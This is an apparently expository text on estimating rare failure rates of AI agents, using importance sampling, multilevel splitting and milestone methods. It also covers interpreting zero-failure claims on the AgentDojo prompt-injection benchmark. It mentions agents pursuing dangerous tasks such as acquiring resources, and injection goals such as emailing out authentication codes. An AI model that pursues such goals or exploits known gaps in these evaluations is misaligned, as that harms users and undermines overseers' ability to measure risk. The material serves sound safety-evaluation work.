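Suppose the folder-tidying agent makes a wrong deletion in 1 of every 100,000 runs, and the proposal does so in 1 of every 10. The original agent could also have produced each of the proposal's failing runs, but with a lower probability. The team can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a run gives the probability of the whole run.

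Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original agent produces run $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal does. The *weight* of the run is

$$w(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If $f(y)$ is 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other, the estimate from $n$ runs of the proposal is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,f(y_i)$$

In words, the team adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by the total number of runs. This estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the agent's true failure rate $p$. The proposal produces run $y$ with probability $Q(y)$, so the average is

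$$\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,f(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,f(y) = p$$

The cancellation requires $Q(y) > 0$ for every failing run $y$ that the agent could produce. If the proposal can never produce some kind of failure, the estimate leaves it out, however many runs the team does.

If the proposal makes every failing run 10,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 runs the team will see about 100 failures, and the estimate is $100 \times 0.0001 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Plain testing would need about 11 million runs to reach the same precision. At 50 cents per run, plain testing would cost $5.6 million, while the 1,000 runs from the proposal would cost $500, plus the cost of building it.

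The ideal proposal would be

$$Q^*(y) = \frac{P(y)\,f(y)}{p}$$

The ideal proposal fails on every run and produces the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as the original agent. Every weight then equals $p$, the original agent's failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $p$, but a good proposal should come close to it by failing often and making every possible failure more likely by about the same factor.

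### How much the failures are worth

A hundred failures with very different weights tell the team less than a hundred with equal weights, because a few of them determine most of the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this. For the weights of the failing runs, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of failures. If a team sees ten failures, nine with a weight of 1 in a million and one with a weight of 1 in 10,000, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the ten failures give little more information than one would.

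Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show where the error comes from. If the proposal fails in a share $r$ of its runs, the variance of the estimate, relative to $p^2$, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)$$

The term $(1-r)/r$ is large when the proposal rarely fails. The chi-square divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the proposal changes the mix of failures. If failures of kind $k$ make up a share $g_k$ of the agent's failures and $h_k$ of the proposal's, with equal weights within each kind, then

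$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{g_k^2}{h_k} - 1$$

$\chi^2$ is zero when the two mixes are the same. In the example above, $r$ is 10% and $\chi^2$ is zero, so the relative variance is $9/1{,}000$, and its square root is the standard error of 9.5%.

With enough runs, the effective sample size divided by the number of failures approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that the same kind of divergence determines how many samples importance sampling needs in general. But a team can calculate the effective sample size only from the failures it has seen, so it can hide the most serious kind of error.

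### When the proposal misses a route to failure

Suppose the folder-tidying agent can go wrong in two ways. In 2 of every million runs, it mistakes a needed file for rubbish because of its name. In 8 of every million, it follows a link out of the folder and deletes what it finds there. Its failure rate is 10 per million, or 1 in 100,000. The table shows what a team would typically see in 1,000 runs of each of three proposals.

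| What the proposal does | Failures seen | Estimate, per million | Reported standard error, per million | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both mistakes 10,000 times likelier | 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 100 |
| Makes filename mistakes in half the runs' setup and link mistakes in the other half | 100 | 10 | 1.1 | 74 |
| Makes only filename mistakes likelier | 100 | 2 | 0.19 | 100 |

For the middle row, the team randomly picks one of two altered agents before each run, one prone to filename mistakes and the other to link mistakes. The bottom row's estimate is only a fifth of the true rate, even though that row has the smallest error bar and equal weights.

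The proposal in the bottom row makes filename mistakes in 10% of its runs, so each of these mistakes has a weight of 1 in 50,000. It still follows a bad link in only 8 of every million runs. A sample of 1,000 runs therefore has a 99.2% chance of including no link mistakes, and the estimate is then about 2 per million. In the remaining 0.8% of cases, one link mistake appears with a weight of about 1, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. These rare jumps make the estimate correct on average.

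The true standard error in the bottom row is about 89 per million, roughly 470 times the reported one and barely below the 100 per million from 1,000 runs of the original agent. The observed effective sample size is also wrong. Link mistakes make up 80% of the agent's failures but only 0.008% of the proposal's, so $\chi^2$ is about 8,000, and each observed failure adds only about 1/8,000 of a failure to the true effective sample size. Yang and colleagues warn that unseen kinds of failure can make $\chi^2$ arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high.

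Researchers who simulate accidents involving self-driving cars and other physical systems know this problem well. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a version of it for the case where the failure set has two separate regions and the proposal covers only one. The estimate then settles at a value that can be far too low, while the measured error looks small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) adds that the risk is greatest when testers can't see inside the system, because they may have no way to find every failure region. Owen says in his lecture slides, *Monte Carlo* (2018), that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

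Missing a route doesn't always matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers two distant regions, one likelier than the other, and argues that requiring a proposal to cover everything can be too strict. If the team's proposal had covered link mistakes and missed filename mistakes, the estimate would have been 8 per million instead of 10, which is close enough for most purposes. But a team that has missed a route doesn't know whether it was the common one.

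The team can check the proposal by taking failing runs from elsewhere, such as user reports or plain tests, and calculating their weights under it. A link mistake would have a weight of about 1, compared with 1 in 50,000 for the filename mistakes, which would show that the proposal had missed something. The team can also do more plain testing, since a plain test of 300,000 runs would have a 91% chance of including at least one link mistake.

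Even a proposal that misses routes to failure can support a claim that the agent is dangerous. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it is 20 or more times the true rate is at most 5%. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the failure rate, with no assumption about missed routes. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which does require such an assumption.

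### No failures from the proposal

If the team runs a proposal 1,000 times and sees no failures, that isn't necessarily much better evidence of safety than 1,000 clean runs of the original agent. The proposal was supposed to fail more often, but the team can't know that it makes the agent's actual failures more likely unless it has seen some, and the alteration may have made them rarer.

The team can get a valid bound by using the original agent for some of the runs. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends including the original system in the proposal because this limits the weights. Before each run, the team uses the original agent with probability $a$ and the altered one otherwise. This combined proposal produces every run with probability at least $a\,P(y)$, so no weight can exceed $1/a$. It also fails with probability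 at least $ap$, so the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is at most $(1-ap)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about

$$\frac{3}{an}$$

If 10% of the runs use the original agent, 1,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, compared with 0.30% from plain testing. Testing the original agent 100 times without a failure would give the same 3% bound, and about 100 of the 1,000 runs use that agent.

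More generally, if no failing run can have a weight above $W$, the bound is $3W/n$. If a proposal made every possible failure at least 10,000 times more likely, $W$ would be 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 runs without a failure would give a bound of 3 in 10 million. To use that figure, the team would have to prove that the proposal makes every possible failure that much more likely, including failures nobody has ever observed. Importance sampling saves effort only when the proposal produces failures and the team can calculate their weights. If a proposal never produces a failure, the team should first suspect that the alteration doesn't work or that the test gives the agent no opportunity to fail.

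Including the original agent raises the standard error only slightly when the proposal works. In the example where both mistakes become 10,000 times more likely, using the original agent for 10% of runs raises the standard error from 9.5% to about 10.1% of the estimate. But including the original agent doesn't solve the problem of missed routes. If the altered agent never follows links, a link mistake occurs in fewer than one in a million runs of the combined proposal.

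The choice between the original and the altered agent has to be made once for the whole run. Some methods instead mix the two models' probabilities at each token, which also ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can. But if the original model has a 10% share at each token, the limit on the weight is 10 per token and $10^{50}$ for a run of 50 tokens, which is too large to give a useful bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed.

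### Rare outputs from random inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the problem for language models and built a test for solutions. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token as its next output. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and always chose the most likely token, so only the input was random. The test used eight kinds of input, including strings of computer code and random English words.

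For each model and kind of input, the experiment used 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. These probabilities came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually produce no examples of a given token.

Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. The version that changed the probability of each input token independently worked better on the smaller models, while the version that accounted for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones. Both outperformed methods that fitted a curve to the model's internal activity and extrapolated to rare outputs. All but the simplest of these extrapolation methods clearly outperformed plain sampling.

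The rarest results are less certain than this ranking suggests. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so even the reference value is rough. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also found that both versions of importance sampling often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they find no input that produces those tokens. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula couldn't handle zeros, so they first adjusted the estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a team testing a real agent wouldn't have.

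Wu and Hilton point out that almost any method of searching for failures can become a method of estimating their probability, if the team can calculate the weights. They also describe a case where this can't work, in which a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no inputs that give that output, although its probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

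### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling for the estimates that showed how much rewording a request can matter. They kept the request fixed and estimated the probability that a model's sampled answer would be harmful. As proposals, they used versions of the same model altered to refuse less often but otherwise close to the original.

A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but these are less like the original model's harmful answers, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength and other settings. For every model they tested, the proposal they chose had a smaller error than the alternatives they compared it with.

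They checked the method against the 10,000 plain samples drawn for each request. Importance sampling gave similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. The advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two.

Plain sampling doesn't favour any particular route to a harmful answer, so this agreement is good evidence that the proposals weren't missing the main routes. But the check left out every request for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answers, so for Olmo-3-7B it covered only about 56 of the 313 requests. The reference values near the limit are also too high on average. A request with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 has a 39% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and its reference value is then at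 least 1 in 10,000, twice the true rate.

Some of the published estimates are far lower than this check could confirm. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is about 1 in 200 billion. The probability may be that low, or the proposal may have found only answers that Phi-4 would almost never give and missed more likely ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request is exactly zero, yet one rewording raised it to 14%. The zero means only that no failures turned up in samples from the proposal, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the model is safe.

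### Verified events down to one in a billion

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events whose probabilities they could verify. They trained each proposal by adjusting the model's own parameters. The training objective rewarded the proposal for making the event more likely and penalised it for moving too far from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal concentrated on a few ways of producing the event, and the estimates were much too low.

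The study covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The true probability of such an event can be estimated without waiting for the token to appear, because the model assigns the token a probability at each step. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every output. With about a million outputs, Yang and colleagues measured a probability of 4 in a billion with a standard error of 0.74%, whereas counting appearances would almost certainly have given zero.

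They asked how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million:

| Length of output | Samples from the proposal | Plain samples | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 1,660 times |
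| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 949 times |

At 50 tokens, the whole process took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 25 days for plain sampling. The saving also stayed above 800-fold when Yang and colleagues required more accurate estimates. Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples for outputs of 10 tokens, about four times as many as GPT-2 Small.

Training a proposal isn't worthwhile for common events. For a three-word sequence with a probability of about 1 in 400, importance sampling needed fewer samples than plain sampling but about 59 times as much computing time. The two methods took equal computing time at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. For the rarest three-word sequence, with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, importance sampling was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling.

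Events that could happen in more ways were harder to estimate. When the three words could appear in any order, importance sampling cut computing time by at most a factor of 11. In a small extra test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal to produce one word, then used it for events that also allowed other words. The error rose as they added alternatives the proposal hadn't learned to produce. This is the same problem as the missed link mistakes. A real failure such as "deletes important data" can probably happen in many more ways than these word events.

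Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly rewrites parts of an output and moves towards versions that score closer to the event. With somewhat more computing time, it gave good estimates for two events with probabilities above 1 in 100,000. It found no examples of three rarer events and estimated their probabilities as zero. Such a search can fail this way even when it passes the standard checks for whether it has run long enough.

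The factor of ten is useful for planning but doesn't turn an estimate into a safety bound. If a team estimates a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, it can't multiply by ten and claim 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million. Yang and colleagues could measure how often their estimates were within a factor of ten because they knew the true probabilities. A team studying a new kind of failure in a new agent doesn't know the true probability, so it can't make the same check.

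### What an agent adds

Agents write far more than 50 tokens in a run, and small differences between the agent's and the proposal's probabilities for each token multiply over the run. Chatterjee and Diaconis (*The sample size required in importance sampling*, 2015) show that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) explains that for rare events, $D$ compares the distribution of the agent's failing runs with the distribution of all the proposal's runs. It is the average, over the agent's failing runs, of the logarithm of the ratio between a run's probabilities under the two distributions.

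For a language model, $D$ is a sum over the tokens. If each token adds 0.01, a run of 50 tokens has a $D$ of 0.5, and the team would need about $e^{0.5}$ samples, which is fewer than two. For a run of 5,000 tokens, $D$ is 50, and the team would need about $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples. A proposal for a long run therefore has to behave almost exactly like the original agent except at a few decisive moments, such as when it chooses which files to delete. Angell and colleagues' method can already switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, after which the weight stops changing.

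The team also needs access to the model. Both Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues altered the model internally, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do. Even if the company could build a proposal another way, it would still need the original model's probability for every token in the run, including any hidden reasoning. These probabilities must reflect the settings used in deployment, such as the temperature.

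Tools need not complicate the calculation. The probability of a run depends on what the agent writes and how the file system responds, but if the file system responds to the same command in the same way for both versions, the probability of its responses cancels out of the weight. Users' replies cancel under the same condition. The team still needs a simulation in which the file system and users respond realistically, including after the agent has done something wrong. The simulation also has to be well isolated, because the team is deliberately running an agent that misbehaves.

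These two studies estimated the failure rate separately for each request, but a deployed agent receives many different tasks. At 50 cents per sample, running 500 samples on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $250,000, more than the $150,000 for a plain test that could rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000. It is cheaper to draw a new task for each run of the proposal. The weighted average is then an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, but the same proposal has to work for every kind of task.

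Mistakes by the judge can easily distort estimates of such small rates. In the example with 100 real failures in 1,000 runs, each failure has a weight of 1 in 10,000, while a typical harmless run has a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless run, the estimate rises from 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 1,000. A person can check for this by reading all 101 flagged runs, starting with those that have the largest weights. Missed failures make the estimate too low, and even one with a large weight won't stand out, because the sum leaves out unflagged runs.

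Because of these difficulties, researchers also look for methods that don't need a proposal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw only from the original model and devote more of their samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

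## Breaking a rare failure into likelier stages

Weighted ensemble sampling belongs to a family of methods called *multilevel splitting*, which leave the agent unchanged. The team saves runs that got partway to a failure, copies them and lets the copies continue. It can then estimate the very small probability of failure as a product of several larger probabilities.

### How splitting works

Suppose the folder-tidying agent makes a wrong deletion in 1 of every million runs, and always gets there in six steps. It leaves the folder it was asked to tidy, opens a shared drive, lists the old files there, marks a needed one as rubbish, writes a command to delete it and runs the command. Of the runs that reach any one of these levels, 1 in 10 reaches the next. The team proceeds as follows:

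1. Start 1,000 runs and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends without reaching it.
2. Save the complete state of every run that reached the level, including the agent's text so far and the contents of the disk.
3. Draw 1,000 starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats, and continue each one until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat up to the last level, which is the wrong deletion itself.

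If $S_k$ runs pass stage $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \prod_{k=1}^{6}\frac{S_k}{1000}$$

With 104, 97, 110, 92, 101 and 95 runs passing the six stages, for example, the estimate is 0.98 in a million.

The relative variance of each stage is $0.9/(0.1 \times 1000)$, or 0.009. The variances of the six stages add up to about 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23% after taking the square root. Plain testing would need some 18 million runs to match that error. At 50 cents per run, that would cost about $9 million, while the 6,000 partial runs would cost at most $3,000.

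Adding stages reduces the error only up to a point. With the same 6,000 runs, two stages with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each would have a relative error of about 88%, while twelve stages would have about the same error as six. The team also has to decide how many copies to make. According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues suggests keeping the number of runs roughly the same at each stage.

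Most failures don't have predefined steps, so the team needs a score that measures how close a run is to failing. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes methods that fix the levels of this score in advance from adaptive methods, which set the levels based on the runs. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) applies an adaptive algorithm to financial contracts. The algorithm repeatedly discards the lowest-scoring runs and replaces them with copies of higher-scoring ones.

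### What the 23% leaves out

The calculation assumes that the runs in each stage are independent and that all runs at a given level are equally likely to go further. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) calls the estimate unbiased under ideal conditions like these. But the 1,000 second-stage runs start from only about 100 saved states, and those states may differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

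Suppose a run that leaves the folder can end in a wrong deletion only if the agent misread its instructions at the start, and that this is true of 1 in 100 such runs. About 100 runs reach the first level, so there is a 37% chance that none of them includes the misreading. In that case, no copy can end in a wrong deletion, and the final estimate is zero. When the sample does include such a run, the estimate is usually too high. Running more copies of the same 100 states doesn't help, but starting more runs from the beginning does.

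Failures that happen without warning are a worse problem. Suppose the agent also empties the wrong folder with its very first command in 1 of every 100,000 runs. Its true failure rate is then 11 per million. Only the 1,000 runs in the first stage start from the beginning, so there is a 99% chance that none of them shows the sudden failure. In that case the team would report about 1 per million with an error of 23%, and it could not tell from its data that the real rate is 11 times higher. Importance sampling goes wrong in the same way when its proposal misses a route to failure.

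The team can again look at failures found elsewhere and check whether the scores rose gradually before each one. If the score was still low just before many of those failures, splitting won't save much effort.

If no run passes a stage, the estimate is zero. For example, if about a tenth of the runs pass each of the first three stages and none of 1,000 passes the fourth, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about $0.001 \times 0.003$, or 3 per million, under the ideal assumptions and ignoring uncertainty in the first three stages. But this bound assumes 1,000 independent trials, although the runs continue from only about 100 saved states, and it covers only failures that pass through the levels.

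### Splitting text as the model writes it

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to a language model's partly written answers. At set points, their method pauses all the answers and sorts them into groups by how likely each seems to end in failure. It then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones until all the groups are about the same size.

To correct for the copying, each answer carries a weight. Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial answers look harmless and ten look suspicious. After the copying there are 500 of each, and the suspicious ones share a total weight of 1%, or 0.00002 each. Each suspicious one that becomes a harmful answer adds 0.00002 to the estimated failure rate. Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is correct on average however the method forms the groups, though bad groups make it less precise.

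They can make it much less precise, as a test with a small model that writes children's stories shows. Liu and colleagues estimated how often it would continue one particular opening with something toxic. About a million plain samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each estimate then used 14,336 samples:

| How the method grouped partial stories | Efficiency compared with plain sampling | Estimates of exactly zero |
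|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 | 91% |
| By the toxicity score of the text so far | 0.38 | 6% |
| By the model's internal activity, then by toxicity score | 2.16 | 3% |

The toxicity score was a poor guide early on because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is going, and the model's internal activity contained more information about that. But the best version in the table was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a typical estimate was off by more than the rate itself. Averages over many repetitions came within a few percent of the reference, but this was partly luck, since the reference is based on only 13 toxic stories.

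Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B. For the three kinds of request they report in most detail, the best version's average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%. The reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the test provides little evidence about rare failures.

The method has a clearer advantage when the team changes its definition of failure after the test. Liu and colleagues first estimated how often stories passed a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples for a lower threshold that about seven times as many stories passed. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Two methods that sample from a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had learned to produce only the most toxic stories. So if a team decides halfway through that moving a file to the wrong place also counts as a failure, it would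 not have to start again.

A company that rents its model could usually group answers only by the score, and in the story test that worked worse than plain sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes another splitting method for this situation, with levels that adapt to the samples.

### Learning the score from examples

The method still needs a score, which *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns from labelled examples. It turns each input or answer into a list of numbers taken from inside a neural network, then measures how close that list is to those of known failures. It uses a variant called *subset simulation*, which keeps roughly the top-scoring tenth of samples at each stage, makes small random changes to those to create new samples, and rejects any that score below the level.

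A classifier made mistakes on slightly altered images of handwritten digits at an average rate of 0.403%. The learned scores gave estimates of 0.402% to 0.403%, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.96% because it counted too many images as failures. A failure rate of about 1 in 250 isn't rare, but the comparison shows that the choice of score can more than double the estimate.

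Wang and colleagues estimated how often users of a language model would get harmful answers if a small share of them were attackers. Their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%. The reference rates were low only because Wang and colleagues multiplied the attacks' success rates, which were 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find a failure that almost never happens in any conversation.

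The method also needs a correction factor, which the team measures on labelled failures. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack but kept the old factor, the error was about 42%. Remeasuring the factor reduced the error to 2.9%. A team that has never seen its agent fail has no failures to use for learning the score or measuring the factor.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value. As with importance sampling, this bound can support a claim that a system is dangerous, but not a claim that it is safe.

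### Moving through activations or endings

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, in which random inputs very rarely make a small model choose a particular token. Text is hard to change by small amounts, so they change the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. The score is the gap between the target token and the strongest other token. Their method avoids many of the zero estimates that importance sampling gave for the rarest tokens.

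But the method samples activations from a curve fitted to the real ones. If real activations reach extreme values more or less often than the curve predicts, the estimate will be wrong however many samples the team draws. Parulekar and Liu trace some large underestimates to this kind of mismatch.

They also propose a scoring rule for comparing methods on events whose true probabilities are known. Unlike Wu and Hilton's formula, it can handle estimates of zero. If $q$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, the new penalty is

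$$\int_q^{\hat{p}} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much larger the penalty is for underestimates than for overestimates. The penalty for a tenfold error is about the same in either direction when $\alpha = 1.5$, but almost five times as large for an underestimate when $\alpha = 2$.

The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method performed best. With $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting beat the strongest activation-extrapolation method on two of the three models and tied with it on the third. With $\alpha = 2$, the extrapolation method won because its errors were mostly overestimates. The comparison with $\alpha = 2$ is more relevant to a safety claim.

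*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses *Markov chains* instead of levels. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before. At each step, the method cuts the current text at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result under a rule that favours some chosen property. Chains whose rules favour the property more or less strongly cover different parts of the property's range, and a weighting formula combines their results into estimates for the original model.

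The test measured how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Each approach used about 400 million tokens, and the chains reached difficulty levels that none of the 4 million plain samples did. The estimates for the rarest outputs are probably right only to within an order of magnitude, because doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly 100%.

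The basic version needs only the model's text, so a company could use it on a rented model. However, the property has to vary by degrees. A wrong deletion either happens or doesn't, so until the chain produces one, nothing guides it towards that failure. The team would need a substitute, such as the number of files the agent has touched outside its folder, which can miss sudden failures just as a splitting score can.

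### Milestones towards a dangerous success

The dangerous event discussed so far has been a mistake by the agent. In tests of dangerous capabilities, it is the agent's success at a harmful task, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. A clean record then means that the agent never succeeded, and underestimating its chance of success makes a capable agent look safe.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) introduced a *milestone method* for such tasks. The method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. For each step, the testers start the agent as if it had already completed the previous ones and record how often it completes that step. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of how often the agent would complete the whole task. The starting states came from a solution written by people, whereas splitting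 takes them from the agent's own successful runs.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times, mostly starting later milestones from the agent's own earlier successes. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the two results agreed for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the milestone method underestimated the success rate, and the true rate was outside the 97.5% interval for seven tasks.

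The agent could also reach the right answer in ways the milestones didn't cover. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depended strongly on one another, so the method should have worked well. They expect larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where an agent can fix the problems in many different orders. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a dangerous task through the milestones and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing it by a shortcut, even a test that measures the milestone route perfectly will miss more than 90% of the risk.

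When the agent couldn't get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used another method. An expert looked through the agent's proposed next actions, ordered from most to least likely, and picked the first that seemed useful. The researchers then multiplied the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$, where $i$ was the action's position on the list. The factor is one half even when the expert picks the first proposal, so ten easy steps reduce the estimate by a factor of 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true rates. They suggested trying weighted ensemble sampling instead, two years before Liu and colleagues applied it to language models.

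### What a setback costs the agent

A milestone test usually covers one attempt at the whole task, but a deployed agent may be able to try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses each time it fails.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a result from Phuong and colleagues' tests. One task had four milestones, and two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Using a Bayesian method, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one go. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead ask how many tries at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

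If the agent has the same chance $p$ of succeeding at each milestone, it fails all 40 attempts with probability $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 2.5% gives $p = 8.8\%$. Equal chances are the worst case, because uneven chances with the same probability of 40 failures would make four successes in a row less likely.

Suppose first that every setback sends the agent back to the start. To finish, it needs four successes in a row. In $B$ attempts, such a sequence can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives $B-3$ possible places. The risk is therefore at most

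$$(B-3)\,p^4$$

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The bound is slightly loose because a new sequence can start only after a setback, and some failed sequences use more than one attempt. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. Ten attempts contain 210 possible arrangements of exactly four successes, but only seven places for four in a row. The same test record then supports the 1% claim for just ten attempts. The table shows the risk for an agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone:

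| Attempts | Every setback erases all progress (upper bound) | Progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.10% | 9.3% |
| 50 | 0.28% | 65% |
| 169 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

When the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it if setbacks erase all progress, but multiplies it by up to 16 if progress is kept. To support the 1% claim for 1,000 attempts, testers would need 16 failed attempts per milestone if setbacks erase all progress and about 1,120 if progress is kept. Agents that can save their progress at only some milestones fall in between.

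A real agent may keep some of its progress after a setback, so it is risky to assume that it loses everything. An agent that fails to rent a server may still have the account it created, and it can leave itself notes about what went wrong. Testers should use the figure for kept progress unless something outside the agent wipes its files, accounts and memory after every setback.

Both figures also depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. The agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment must never be higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this because it never includes states that the agent reached by itself after many failures. The assumption could fail if the agent finds its own half-finished work easier to continue than a human's, or if a user helps it.

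The calculation also requires that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. The milestone method went wrong in Højmark and colleagues' experiment because this condition didn't hold. A hidden cause shared by all the attempts would also violate the transport assumption, as in the earlier example of a two-stage attack.

Learning from failed attempts could greatly increase the risk even when every setback erases the agent's other progress. If experience doubled an agent's chance at each milestone from 8.8% to 17.6%, the upper bound on its risk over 169 attempts would rise from 1% to 16%.

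## Checking published claims about agents

When a paper reports a 0% failure rate for an agent, the figure usually comes from testing the agent on a fixed set of tasks or attacks. To check the claim with the zero-failure formula, a reader first needs to know how many trials were run and what counted as a trial.

### What 0% on AgentDojo means

Many of these results come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection. It has 97 tasks that a user might give an agent and 27 goals that an attacker might have, such as emailing out an authentication code, spread over four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The benchmark pairs each task with every goal in the same environment, which makes 629 cases in total. The workspace, for example, has 40 tasks and six goals, which makes 240 cases.

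If no attack succeeds in 629 cases, the upper bound on the average attack success rate over those particular cases is 0.48%. A company that deploys the agent will face attackers with other goals, and the benchmark includes only 27 goals. Counting each goal as one observation, the result is compatible with attacks succeeding every time for up to 10.5% of such goals. Counting each user task as one observation, the upper bound is 3.0%.

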